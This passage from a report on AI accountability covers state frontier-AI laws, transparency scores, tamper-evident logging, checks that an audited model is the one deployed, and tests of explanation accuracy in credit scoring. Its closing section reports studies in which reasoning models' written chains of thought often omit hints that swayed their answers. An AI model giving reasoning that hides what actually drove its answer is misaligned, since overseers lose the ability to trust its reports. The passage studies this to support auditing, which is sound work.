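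Large developers must also publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they set danger thresholds, decide whether to release a model, protect its weights from theft and manage the risks of using it internally. They must review it every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. They must also follow it, so the state can hold a company to promises the company wrote itself. This rewards vague drafting, because an inspector can test almost nothing in a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards".

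New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was rather different when Governor Kathy Hochul approved it on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. IAPP's *The new frontier* dates the amendment to March 2026 and describes it as bringing New York into line with California. The New York State Senate's text of the amendment repeals the original article and replaces it with one that has the same computing and revenue thresholds. The new article applies from 1 January 2027.

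The publication duties in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) repeat California's almost word for word. However, California requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic in its framework, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, which could help an inspector. New York also forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that names the company's owners and a contact for officials. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires developers to renew the statement at least every two years and the state to publish a list of those who have filed. Both states' laws also cover incident reporting, and California's protects whistleblowers.

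Federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state ones, has threatened both acts but has not yet displaced them. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state statute by order. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft that would override state laws for three years. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that a Senate draft would also override them. Congress had passed neither by early December. New York has meanwhile opened registration for large developers, and on 17 November its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the state's act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has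 also enacted a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

### Who gets which version

| Document | Public | Downstream business | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex IV file | Nothing from the file itself, to protect trade secrets and security | Instructions for use; code and full test reports withheld as trade secrets | The whole file, on request |
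| Model Documentation Form | Nothing required, for the same reasons | Uses, licence, input limits, type and origin of data; computing power and energy use withheld, since a customer can build on the model without them | Items that an authority needs for its work, on request |
| Public summary of training content | The whole summary; smaller web domains left out to limit trade-secret exposure and length | Same as the public | Same, plus fuller data records through the Form |
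| SB 53 and RAISE framework and report | Everything except redactions for trade secrets, security, public safety or legal reasons | Same as the public | Same, plus confidential summaries of risks from internal use |
| Voluntary datasheet or card | Whatever the developer chooses | More, if the contract requires it | More, if another law allows a demand |

Some of these reasons are better than others. A detailed account of how a model evaded its safeguards could help an attacker, and a competitor could copy a training recipe. Neither risk justifies withholding error rates for freelancers from a bank, since those rates show how well the product works, not how to build it. The two states usefully require a developer that redacts a passage to describe what it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and to keep the full text for five years, so that an inspector can at least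 ask about the missing part.

Splitting one account into several also creates a risk that the versions will contradict each other. The vendor's marketing team may round a figure up, or an engineer may correct the regulator's file and forget the bank's copy. The safest practice is to keep one master file with numbered entries and extract each reader's version from it. If the loan entry is number 41, it should show 19% in every version that includes it.

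### How well developers document

The longest-running measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers began in 2023. *Foundation model* is another name for a general-purpose model. The researchers score companies on 100 questions, called indicators, such as whether the company discloses the computing power used in its final training run. They write down in advance what would count as a satisfactory answer, collect information about each company's flagship model, and let the companies respond before publishing the scores. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the third edition and compares it with the first two.

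| Edition | Companies scored | Where the information came from | Indicators | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public material that the researchers gathered | Original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that the companies submitted | Same 100 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Company reports for seven, the researchers' own searches for six | Revised 100 | 41 | 95 |

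The averages rose and then fell sharply, but they are not directly comparable because the method changed each time. In 2024 companies could publish previously unreleased facts in their submissions, and they did so for 16.6 indicators on average, so much of the improvement came from companies being asked. In 2025 the researchers added questions about how companies acquire data and how people use the models, where disclosure is poor, and scored xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. xAI and Midjourney shared the lowest score, 14.

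The newcomers cannot explain the whole fall, because several companies scored in both years also dropped. Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29, OpenAI by 14, and Google, Anthropic and Amazon by six or less. Harder questions may account for part of this. Companies that stopped disclosing something they had disclosed before are better evidence of a real decline. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it remained among the three highest scorers. Some companies have clearly become more secretive, but the drop in the average score is a poor measure of how much more.

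The detailed results are more useful to someone writing a duty. Companies publish many evaluations, but often describe their methods in too little detail for an outsider to repeat them. None of the 13 companies adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with its test questions, so a reader cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memory. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, although IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which have reason to demand such information. Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest developers, which cluster in the middle, want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the scores also reflect effort put into the exercise. The index measures whether a company disclosed something and cannot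 establish that the disclosure is true.

An earlier study by Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards written by ordinary developers on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. The developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least. Much like the large companies, they readily described what they built and said less about where it fails.

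### How documentation goes wrong

A file goes out of date when the product changes and nobody updates the documentation. An inspector can check for this by comparing dates. If version 3.2 went live in April and the newest test in the file is from the previous June, the file doesn't show that anyone tested the version the bank is using. A change in settings can also make a file out of date. If it gives error rates at a pass mark of 55 and the bank has moved to 60, those rates no longer apply, even though the model is the same.

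A related fault is to report a result under a product name, such as "our credit model" or the name of a chatbot, with no version number or list of changes. The vendor can then quote its best result from any year. If the designer challenges her score, nobody can tell which tests apply to the model that produced it, unless the bank's logs happen to identify the version.

Claims without a method look more respectable because they often include a number. But readers can't check "94% accurate" any more than "tested for fairness" unless they know what the model predicted, for whom, and what counted as correct. If 94% of borrowers repay, a model that predicts everyone will repay is 94% accurate. A simple way to check an entry is to ask a competent outsider to write out, from the entry alone, the steps for repeating the test. The entry is incomplete wherever the outsider has to guess.

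Inspectors can usually recognise documentation written for marketing by its limitations section. A sentence such as "like all AI systems, the model may occasionally make mistakes" gives no information about the particular model. Other signs are adjectives where figures should be, and comparisons only with rivals that do worse. An inspector should look for at least one result that the company would rather not have published, like the 11-point gap in the loan entry. If a long file has none, the model may be excellent, but more often someone has edited out the unfavourable results.

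Documentation can also come too late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, when people were already relying on the model. To prevent this, SB 53 and the RAISE Act require the report before or at release.

### The burden, and how to lighten it

Complying with these duties has a real cost. Companies object that it is too high, but that objection fails for those the amended RAISE Act treats as large. An analyst at AEI asked several leading language models to estimate the work needed to comply with the act before its amendment, and got between 1,070 and 2,810 hours for the first year. This is weak evidence, since the models had no compliance records to draw on. But even at the top figure, and assuming $500 an hour, the total is about $1.4 million, or less than 0.3% of revenue for the smallest of these companies.

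It is much stronger for the loan vendor, with nine employees and perhaps customers in several countries. The worst of the burden is writing up the same test for a bank's questionnaire, a regulator's form and a second regulator's slightly different form. Matching rules reduce this duplication. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that because New York aligned its law with California's, developers have so far avoided the substantial extra burden that supporters of pre-emption predicted.

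Shared templates do the same for smaller firms. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit with many corporate members, held a session on documentation with NIST and a group of businesses. Its *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* (2026) reports support for a common template with agreed definitions, and for "profiles" in which each sector specifies how the fields apply to it. A lending profile could require every vendor to report results for freelancers, so no vendor would have to decide whether this was "appropriate". The participants also wanted plain language and worked examples, because information that readers cannot interpret makes transparency "performative". Developers can still leave fields blank, as the half-empty cards on Hugging Face show, so a profile should require a reason for every blank field.

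Legislators can also vary the duty by tier. The two states set tiers by computing power and revenue, which makes sense for catastrophic risks from a few very large models. The AI Act allows small companies to supply the Annex IV information in a simplified form. For credit scoring, company size is a poor guide to harm, because lenders can use a model written by nine people to refuse half a million applicants. It would be better to shorten the descriptive parts of the file for small vendors and keep the test entries in full. The loan entry has only nine rows, which a vendor can complete in an afternoon once it has run the test.

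## Keeping records that outsiders can trust

A vendor can fill in those nine rows without running any test. An inspector who reads that 247 of 1,300 freelancers scored below 60 is relying on the vendor's word until she sees the individual scores and has some assurance that nobody made them up shortly before her visit. Unlike technical documentation, a log is a record that the system writes automatically as each event happens. People can falsify logs too, but it takes more work and can be detected.

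### What firms have to log

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use. The article lists required contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. Because there is no such list for credit scoring, the vendor could log only error messages and each day's average score and argue that this serves all three purposes, even though nobody could reconstruct the designer's refusal from those logs.

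VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a note from the German electrical engineering association, describes draft standards that call for logging during routine operation, during automated checks and whenever a person intervenes, but don't impose a fixed set of fields. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final-draft stage.

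activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26*, for deployers, give the same retention period: as long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Each firm owes this only for logs under its control. If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, the bank may control no logs at all, so the purchase contract should require copies. Banks must keep theirs with the records that financial law already demands, which may mean a longer period. Six months would be too short for credit scoring, because a refused applicant may sue in month nine and a borrower may default in year three.

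A system that can keep logs may not be keeping them. Amazon Bedrock, a service through which companies rent AI models, leaves request logging off by default, according to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a review by the consultancy noze.

### Reconstructing one refusal

For the designer, a sufficient record would look like this (the details are invented).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 May 2026, 10:42 |
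| Input | Declared income €41,000; income used 0; card balance 62% of limit; all other values the model received |
| Rule applied to the input | Two-year rule for freelancers, fourth edition |
| Model version | 3.2, with the hash of the model file |
| Threshold | 60, in force since 1 February 2026 |
| Output | 57, refused |
| Human action | Clerk 117 confirmed at 10:44 without changes; appeals desk upheld on 2 June |

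An inspector can run version 3.2 on these inputs and check whether it returns 57. If she then replaces the zero with €41,000 and the score rises to 71, the refusal came from the bank's income rule. Firms easily overlook that row because the rule takes effect before the model receives any input.

A version number is weak evidence by itself, since an engineer can retrain a model and keep the number. A *hash*, a short code calculated from a file's contents, is stronger evidence because changing a single weight produces a different code. The engineering guide in aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* also recommends a unique identifier for each training run and each dataset, so that an investigator can trace a model to the data used to train it.

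Firms often document human oversight badly. IAPP observes that teams tend to point to an organisational chart, when the real evidence is a named reviewer, that person's authority, what triggers an intervention, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Timestamps help because they can reveal when no real review took place, as when a clerk confirms 400 refusals at eight seconds each.

### When an agent does part of the work

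Suppose the language model that reads bank statements now works as an *agent*, which chooses its own steps and operates other software. It downloads the designer's statements, looks up her business in a register, and classifies a €9,000 payment as a one-off. The bank needs to log every tool call, including what the agent sent and what came back, along with the documents it read and the permissions it had. It also needs to log the exact instructions in force at the time, because someone who adds "treat irregular payments as one-off" could lower the income the bank calculates for thousands of freelancers without changing the model version.

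*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and versions fall short of Article 12 when people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles and poor delegation. The clerk may assume the agent checked the tax returns while the agent's instructions leave that to the clerk, yet every tool call in the log would look normal. A log entry for each handover, stating who has to check what, would reveal the gap.

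Agents are also hard to rerun. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, explains that hosted language models can give different answers to identical requests because of rounding in batched computation, variable routing inside the model, and updates that the provider doesn't announce. Kadaboina proposes a standard record of each important claim an agent makes, including its source, who checked it, when and how, and a hash of the source at that time. An auditor could then compare the agent's income figure with the stored statement even if a second run produced a different figure. Kadaboina acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether courts or regulators would accept such a record where exact repetition is impossible.

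### Making later changes visible

The bank's administrators can edit a log on the bank's own server. A hash chain makes such edits detectable.

1. The system writes record 1 and computes its hash, h(1).
2. When record 2 arrives, the system joins h(1) to it and hashes the two together, which gives h(2).
3. It continues in this way, so that h(t) = H(h(t−1), record(t)), where H is the hash function. It stores each hash beside its record.
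4. An auditor recomputes all the hashes from the beginning and compares them with the stored ones.

Suppose that after the designer complains, someone changes her declared income in record 4,812 from €41,000 to zero. The record's recomputed hash no longer matches the stored one. If that person also replaces the stored hash, the mismatch appears in record 4,813 instead, because its hash was computed using the old hash of record 4,812.

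The culprit can get round this by recomputing every later hash too, which takes a computer seconds. So the bank has to deposit its newest hash with someone outside the firm, for example by sending it to the supervisor every midnight. A hash is only 64 characters long under SHA-256, a common standard, so the supervisor needs hardly any storage. If someone later changes a record made before the deposit, the bank's chain will no longer match the supervisor's copy. Someone can still change a record made since the last deposit without leaving a trace, so more frequent deposits are safer. The supervisor should also publish the hashes or share them with auditors, because otherwise the bank could keep one chain for the supervisor and another for everyone else.

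A chain cannot show that a record was true when the system wrote it. If the clerk enters zero for an applicant who earns €41,000, the chain preserves the zero. It also cannot show that the log is complete, because a bank that never logs an awkward application still has a valid chain. To make such omissions detectable, the bank can print each record's hash on the applicant's letter. If the designer's hash is missing from the log, she has evidence that the bank removed her record or never entered it. Auditors can also compare the number of logged refusals with the number of letters the bank posted.

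### How many records to check

To find false records, an auditor has to compare them with evidence from outside the log, such as tax returns or a phone call to the applicant. Checking 200,000 records this way is impractical, but a random sample of 300 can be enough to reveal a problem. If 1% of the records are false, the chance that all 300 are sound is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record.

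If only 0.1% of the records are false, the probability that a random sample of 300 includes at least one of them falls to 1 − 0.999<sup>300</sup>, about 26%, and the auditor needs to check around 3,000 records to raise it to 95%. In a log of 200,000 records, 0.1% still affects 200 people. A clean sample of 300 is therefore good evidence against widespread falsification, but it could easily miss a few targeted changes.

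These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every false record. If the check misses half of them, the 95% falls to 78%. The bank must also be unable to choose or predict the sample, so the auditor should draw it after the bank has lodged its hash. The auditor needs far fewer checks if it knows where to look. If all 2,000 false records concern the bank's 8,000 refused freelancers, one in four of those freelancers' records is false, and eleven random checks among them give a 96% chance of finding at least one.

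### Is the audited model the one in use?

Even accurate records may describe the wrong model, because the vendor could give the auditor a careful version and run a cheaper one for customers. To guard against this, the vendor submits a hash of its model file before the audit, which cryptographers call a *commitment*. An inspector with access to the bank's servers can then hash the file in use and compare the two hashes. When the model runs on someone else's machines, outsiders see only its replies, so they need another method.

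#### Fingerprints

A model fingerprint is a pattern in a model's replies that an outsider can compare with the replies of a reference copy. For the loan model, an auditor can resend 300 test applications, and any real difference in the scores shows that the model has changed. Language models may word their answers differently each time, so auditors have to compare them statistically.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) evaluated such tests against dishonest providers. A provider might store the weights at lower precision (quantisation) to save money, or use a substitute for only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites the earlier paper's finding that fingerprinting misses quantised substitutes. Newer tests are more sensitive. The method in *API-TAIL* (2026) detects a provider that substitutes another model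 for 10% of requests. It needs a few hundred requests, which cost cents, and a few minutes of computing. It also met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 ordinary honest services tested.

The auditor needs a reference copy of the model, and the provider must be unable to recognise the test requests, or it could answer those with the right model. The results are evidence about the service as a whole and cannot show which model was used to refuse the designer. Researchers have tried fingerprints on commercial services, but routine use seems rare. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of firms that resell access to well-known models, reports that systematic checks of that market are largely absent. The tests are cheap enough that a supervisor could start running them now.

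#### Signed statements from secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that nobody can extract, producing a signed statement called an *attestation*.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses attestation to link an audit to later use of the model. The auditor loads the tests into the sealed area, and the provider loads the encrypted model. The hardware runs the tests and signs a statement that links the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the data. This statement goes into a public log. Afterwards, each reply comes with a statement that the audited model produced it. The designer's letter could include such a statement for her 57.

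Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed language model with 8 billion weights on Amazon's hardware. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 in the sealed area, $2.61 outside it on the same number of processor cores, and $0.12 on a graphics processor, the usual hardware for AI. They expected a version built for secure graphics processors to cost about five times as much as ordinary use. The attestation itself is quick, taking about 1.2 seconds on a secure processor and graphics processor together (*EnclaveX*, 2026).

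Anyone who relies on the statement has to trust the chip's maker and assume that nobody has broken into the chip. noze notes that NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its guarantee for one widely used chip. This exclusion matters most when the firm under audit owns the machines. Cloud companies already rent out secure hardware, but its use for audits is less mature. Schnabl and colleagues compare their design with Apple's Private Cloud Compute, whose software outsiders can inspect.

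#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a firm convince others that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes proofs that a prediction is the output of the committed model on the declared input. In a case close to the loan example, *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes how a financial institution can prove to an auditing company that its credit scores come from the approved model. The proof depends on cryptographic assumptions and correct software, so nobody has to trust a chip maker.

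The main obstacle for language models has been the amount of computation that proofs require. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. The lighter method it proposes takes about 12 milliseconds to check, but discloses only the values along one path through the network, which makes it more like a spot check. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a 4,096-token run of a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds, for about six cents. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the run. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and roughly 19,000 proofs would reveal secret weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

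Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which does keep the weights secret. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times the ordinary computation. Solberg points out that it proves only one token of a reply by default. Both systems also replace the original model with a version that uses whole-number arithmetic, and the proof applies to that version. In one test, Sable's version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions, so an auditor has to test the whole-number version.

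The loan model has only several million weights and produces a single number, so proving its scores should take far less computation than any of this. But FlashProve is still a prototype, and noze describes the ordinary log as the level of proof available in production.

#### A matching model can still be a bad one

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* how a provider can cheat while every proof stays valid. A provider that knows the audit data in advance can craft training data so that the model performs well on exactly those cases. One such model could pass an audit with over 99% accuracy but score below 30% on fresh cases of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable.

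The defence is for the vendor to lodge the hash of version 3.2 before the auditor draws test loans that the vendor has never seen. Even a perfect proof would confirm only that the model gives 57 for the designer's recorded inputs, including her income of zero. For this bank, keeping every model file, lodging the hashes and letting an auditor rerun sampled cases would probably be enough. The more expensive tools make more sense when the model runs elsewhere or an audit must reach a high assurance level.

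### Logs and privacy

A log that can reconstruct every refusal contains financial details about everyone the bank has assessed. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires firms to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. The AI Act's retention duties are expressly subject to data-protection law. datenschutz-notizen, a German privacy blog, treats the Act's six-month minimum as a baseline for retention schedules. A bank that keeps personal details for longer should be able to give a reason, such as the time limit for bringing a lawsuit.

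The usual first step is to replace names with codes and store the key to the codes separately. This limits the damage from a leak, but the records remain personal data because the bank can still identify people. Access rules also help. Under the draft standards that VDE describes, logs include user identities only where privacy permits, and third parties receive logs only if they can guarantee secure storage and later deletion.

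Removing a record from a hash chain breaks the chain, so the bank can keep personal details in a separate store and put only their hash in the chain. It can later delete the details and leave the hash in place. The bank should add a long random number to each record before hashing it, because otherwise someone could hash every plausible income and look for a match. It should delete that number along with the details.

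Once the bank deletes an applicant's details, an auditor can no longer check them against a tax return, so the bank has to keep them until the next audit. If it deletes them after six months and is audited once a year, the auditor won't be able to check half of the year's refusals.

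## Testing whether an explanation is accurate

With complete records, an auditor can rerun version 3.2 on the designer's inputs and confirm that it returns 57. The rerun doesn't confirm the two reasons in the bank's letter, her low recorded income and high card balance, because the bank worked those out separately. It used a method that someone chose and could have set up differently. How an auditor can test the reasons depends on the kind of explanation the letter contains.

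### Models simple enough to read

Suppose the vendor replaces its neural network with a points table of twelve lines. One line gives up to 20 points for income, and another gives up to 10 for low use of a credit card. Any clerk can add up an applicant's points on paper. The explanation is faithful to the model because they are the same table. But the table doesn't justify making income worth up to 20 points, and it doesn't show that a clerk entered zero because of the two-year rule.

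Even with a readable scoring table, the "main reason" for a refusal depends on what the applicant's points are compared with. Suppose an applicant gets 8 of the 20 points for income and 2 of the 10 for card use. He is 12 points below the maximum on income and 8 below on card use, so by that comparison income is the main reason. But if the average applicant gets 10 for income and 8 for card use, he is 2 points below average on income and 6 below on card use, which makes card use the main reason. Both answers are correct, so the bank has to choose a comparison unless a rule specifies one.

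### Shapley values

Nobody can read the vendor's actual network, so the bank needs a substitute. A common one is a *feature attribution*, which divides a score among the inputs. The best-known attribution is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players:

φ<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) )

Here φ<sub>j</sub> is the share of input j, n is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set S of inputs that excludes j. The term v(S) is the average score when the model receives the applicant's own values for the inputs in S and values from a reference group for the rest. In words, the bank reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time, notes how much each one changes the score, and averages over every possible order.

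In a simplified example, a loan model uses only income and debt, and an applicant scores 10. Group A is all the bank's applicants. Group B is people who want a loan to pay off other debts, most of whom owe about as much as this applicant.

| The applicant's own values used | Average score, group A | Average score, group B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 30 |
| Income only | 40 | 12 |
| Debt only | 30 | 26 |
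| Both | 10 | 10 |

Two inputs can be revealed in two orders, and each input's share is its average effect across both. In group A, income lowers the score by 10 if the bank reveals it first (50 to 40) and by 20 if the bank reveals it after debt (30 to 10), so its share is −15. Debt lowers the score by 20 if it comes first and by 30 if it comes second, so its share is −25. The shares add up to −40, the full change from 50 to 10, because Shapley values always add up to the full change. In group B, income lowers the score by 18 or 16, depending on the order, and debt lowers it by 4 or 2, so their shares are −17 and −3.

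The main reason given for a credit decision can depend on whom the applicant is compared with, even if the applicant and the model stay the same. For example, an applicant's debt may be the main reason in one comparison, but among people with heavy debts his own are ordinary, and the main reason becomes his income. *Do not explain without context* (2021) demonstrated the effect on a credit-scoring model by comparing one borrower with all applicants, with those who had repaid, and with those who had defaulted.

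The choice of comparison group can change the main reason given in many refusal letters. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records, trained a model to predict default and refused the riskiest 20%. In each of five runs, they explained 400 refusals by comparing each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. Switching from a random 50 to the 50 whom the model treated most like the applicant changed the main reason for 32% of refusals.

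In the most extreme case, the applicant had one payment more than 90 days late and was using 53% of his credit limit. Compared with randomly chosen applicants who had narrowly passed, late payment was by far the largest reason, and his credit use counted slightly in his favour. The comparison was then made with similar applicants who had passed. They had all paid late too, so credit use became the largest reason, with nearly twice the weight of late payment.

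*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) adapted the method to the US rules on credit refusals, but those rules don't settle which reference group to use. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that the official interpretations describe comparisons both with people at or slightly above the pass mark and with all applicants. A duty to give "the main reasons" therefore has to specify the reference group, for example everyone who scored between 60 and 65 in the previous twelve months. The bank should also keep that group's records, since nobody can recompute the shares without them.

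A refusal letter also needs to give the direction of each reason, such as whether a credit history was too long or too short. The applicant in the extreme case had held a credit account for more than 24 years, yet the length of his credit history counted against him when he was compared with randomly chosen applicants who passed. Sudjianto and Burakov had deliberately built their simulation so that a short history lowers risk for people who use much of their credit limit. An applicant who read only "length of credit history" in the letter would assume that his history was too short.

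### Counterfactuals

A *counterfactual explanation* specifies a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision, such as "With €3,000 less debt you would have been accepted." *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) observes that Shapley values do not generally tell people what to change, partly because they do not show the best direction in which to change each input.

Counterfactuals are also the easiest explanations to check. The auditor subtracts €3,000 from the recorded debt, reruns the version that made the decision, and sees whether the score reaches 60. She could do this for every letter the bank sent last year. But she has to change linked inputs together. If she lowers a card balance without also lowering the "share of limit used", she is scoring a record that no real applicant could have.

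A successful rerun shows that one statement is true of one version of the model, with everything else held constant. It doesn't prove that debt was the main reason for the refusal, since €1,500 more income might have had the same effect. It also doesn't guarantee a loan next spring, because the bank may have raised its pass mark by then. A true statement can also be useless, such as telling the designer she would have been accepted with an income of €41,000 when she already earns that much.

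### Fidelity tests

Attributions are harder to check, because no single rerun can confirm that debt deserves −25. Auditors have several partial tests.

In a *deletion test*, the tester replaces one input with values from the reference group and measures how far the score moves. The inputs that the explanation ranks highest should move it most. For the applicant who scored 10, using group A as the reference, deleting debt raises the score to 40 and deleting income raises it to 30, so an explanation that ranks debt first passes. Using group B, deleting debt raises the score only to 12 and deleting income raises it to 26, so an explanation that ranks income first passes. A deletion test can expose a ranking that is wrong for its own reference group, but a regulator cannot use it to decide which group to require.

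The result also depends on how the tester removes inputs. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, describes how attributions shift when researchers change how they mask parts of an image. Duplicate inputs can also distort the result. As Sudjianto and Burakov explain, if two fields record the same late payment, removing either one leaves the information in the other, so each looks unimportant.

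Another test uses a model whose workings are known. The vendor could write a small model in which debt counts exactly twice as much as income, run its explanation method on it, and see whether the method recovers that ratio. Sudjianto and Burakov ran a related test. They had written the formula for default risk themselves, so they could explain each refusal from both the trained model and the true formula, using the same comparison group. The main reason matched for 93.2% of applicants, so the model's imperfect learning changed it for about 7% of refusals, far fewer than the 32% affected by the choice of comparison group. The applicants were simulated, with six tidy groups of inputs, and agreement may be lower on real records.

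A *stability test* checks whether the reasons stay the same when the input changes in ways that shouldn't matter. If raising the designer's card balance by €5 changes the main reason from "card balance" to "number of recent applications", the bank has little basis for giving her either one. Passing this test is necessary but proves little by itself, because a method that gave "low income" as the reason for every applicant would also pass.

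### When methods and models disagree

Researchers call conflicting attributions for the same prediction the *disagreement problem*. They usually measure it by rank correlation, which is 1 when two explanations rank the inputs in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which median correlations were below 0.5 between methods that many people treat as interchangeable.

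Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because methods that use different reference values calculate different quantities. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that it would be strange if they agreed. An auditor faced with two conflicting explanations should first check that both explain the same output, divide the inputs in the same way and fill in missing values in the same way. *GRANITE* (2026) offers a way to find regions of the data where explanations agree. A vendor could use it to report which kinds of applicant get consistent explanations.

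Choosing a different model can also change the reasons for a decision without changing the decision. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression (a simple weighted sum) on each of 24 datasets. The study compared the models' Shapley values in 93,510 pairs, using only cases where all five models made the same prediction. In 35.4% of pairs the rank correlation was below 0.5, and in 76.8% the models differed on at least one of the top three inputs. When two models both rated defendants high-risk, the largest factor was prior convictions in one model and age in the other.

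The largest differences were between trees and logistic regression. Thackshanaramana calculated the Shapley values with one algorithm for trees and another for logistic regression, which may account for part of the gap. In a follow-up experiment, XGBoost, a tree-based model, was retrained with a new random seed, and its explanations always agreed with those from before. This is probably weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling.

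Pairs of neural networks of the same kind scored below 0.5 in 34.4% of comparisons, which is more worrying for the loan vendor. The vendor could retrain its network without changing any decision and still alter the reasons in many of the bank's letters.

Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score, which is the rank correlation between several models that make the same prediction, averaged over all pairs. A fifth model agreed with the other four 89.2% of the time when their score was above 0.7, and 34.1% of the time when it was below 0.5. Thackshanaramana suggests sending low-scoring cases to a human reviewer. The score is a rule of thumb without statistical guarantees, and it needs several trained models, though a vendor will often have these left over from development.

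An explanation with a low score can still be true. The designer is entitled to ask why this model refused her, and explanations from other models don't affect the answer. But a low score is a reason for the bank not to tell her that the cause lies in her finances, since an equally good model would have produced a different explanation.

Finally, a firm can make after-the-fact explanations look innocent on purpose, so auditors should run these tests themselves instead of accepting the firm's results.

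### A language model's written reasoning

The language model that sorts payments in the bank's statements can write out its reasoning before it answers, in a text called a *chain of thought*. For the €9,000 payment to the designer, it might write "one-off, because this client has not paid her before". The model may have reached its answer in another way, even though this text reads like a record of the decision.

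*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires that information in the prompt reach the answer through the written reasoning. A tester therefore checks whether the reasoning is both sufficient and necessary to produce the answer. Both checks are needed because reasoning can look sufficient and closely match the answer even when the model answered directly from the prompt and the reasoning is a rationalisation.

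The standard experiment adds a hint to a question and checks whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints pointing to a wrong answer, in 41,832 runs. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, so the hint had evidently influenced it. A judge model then checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The worst model did so in 39.7% of cases and the best in 89.9%, and the rate was not strongly related to model size.

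The reasoning acknowledged some kinds of hint far more often than others. It acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, a professor's opinion in 53.9%, and a claim that the model had chosen this answer before in 35.5%. In the bank's system, an earlier clerk's note on the file could act much like that last hint.

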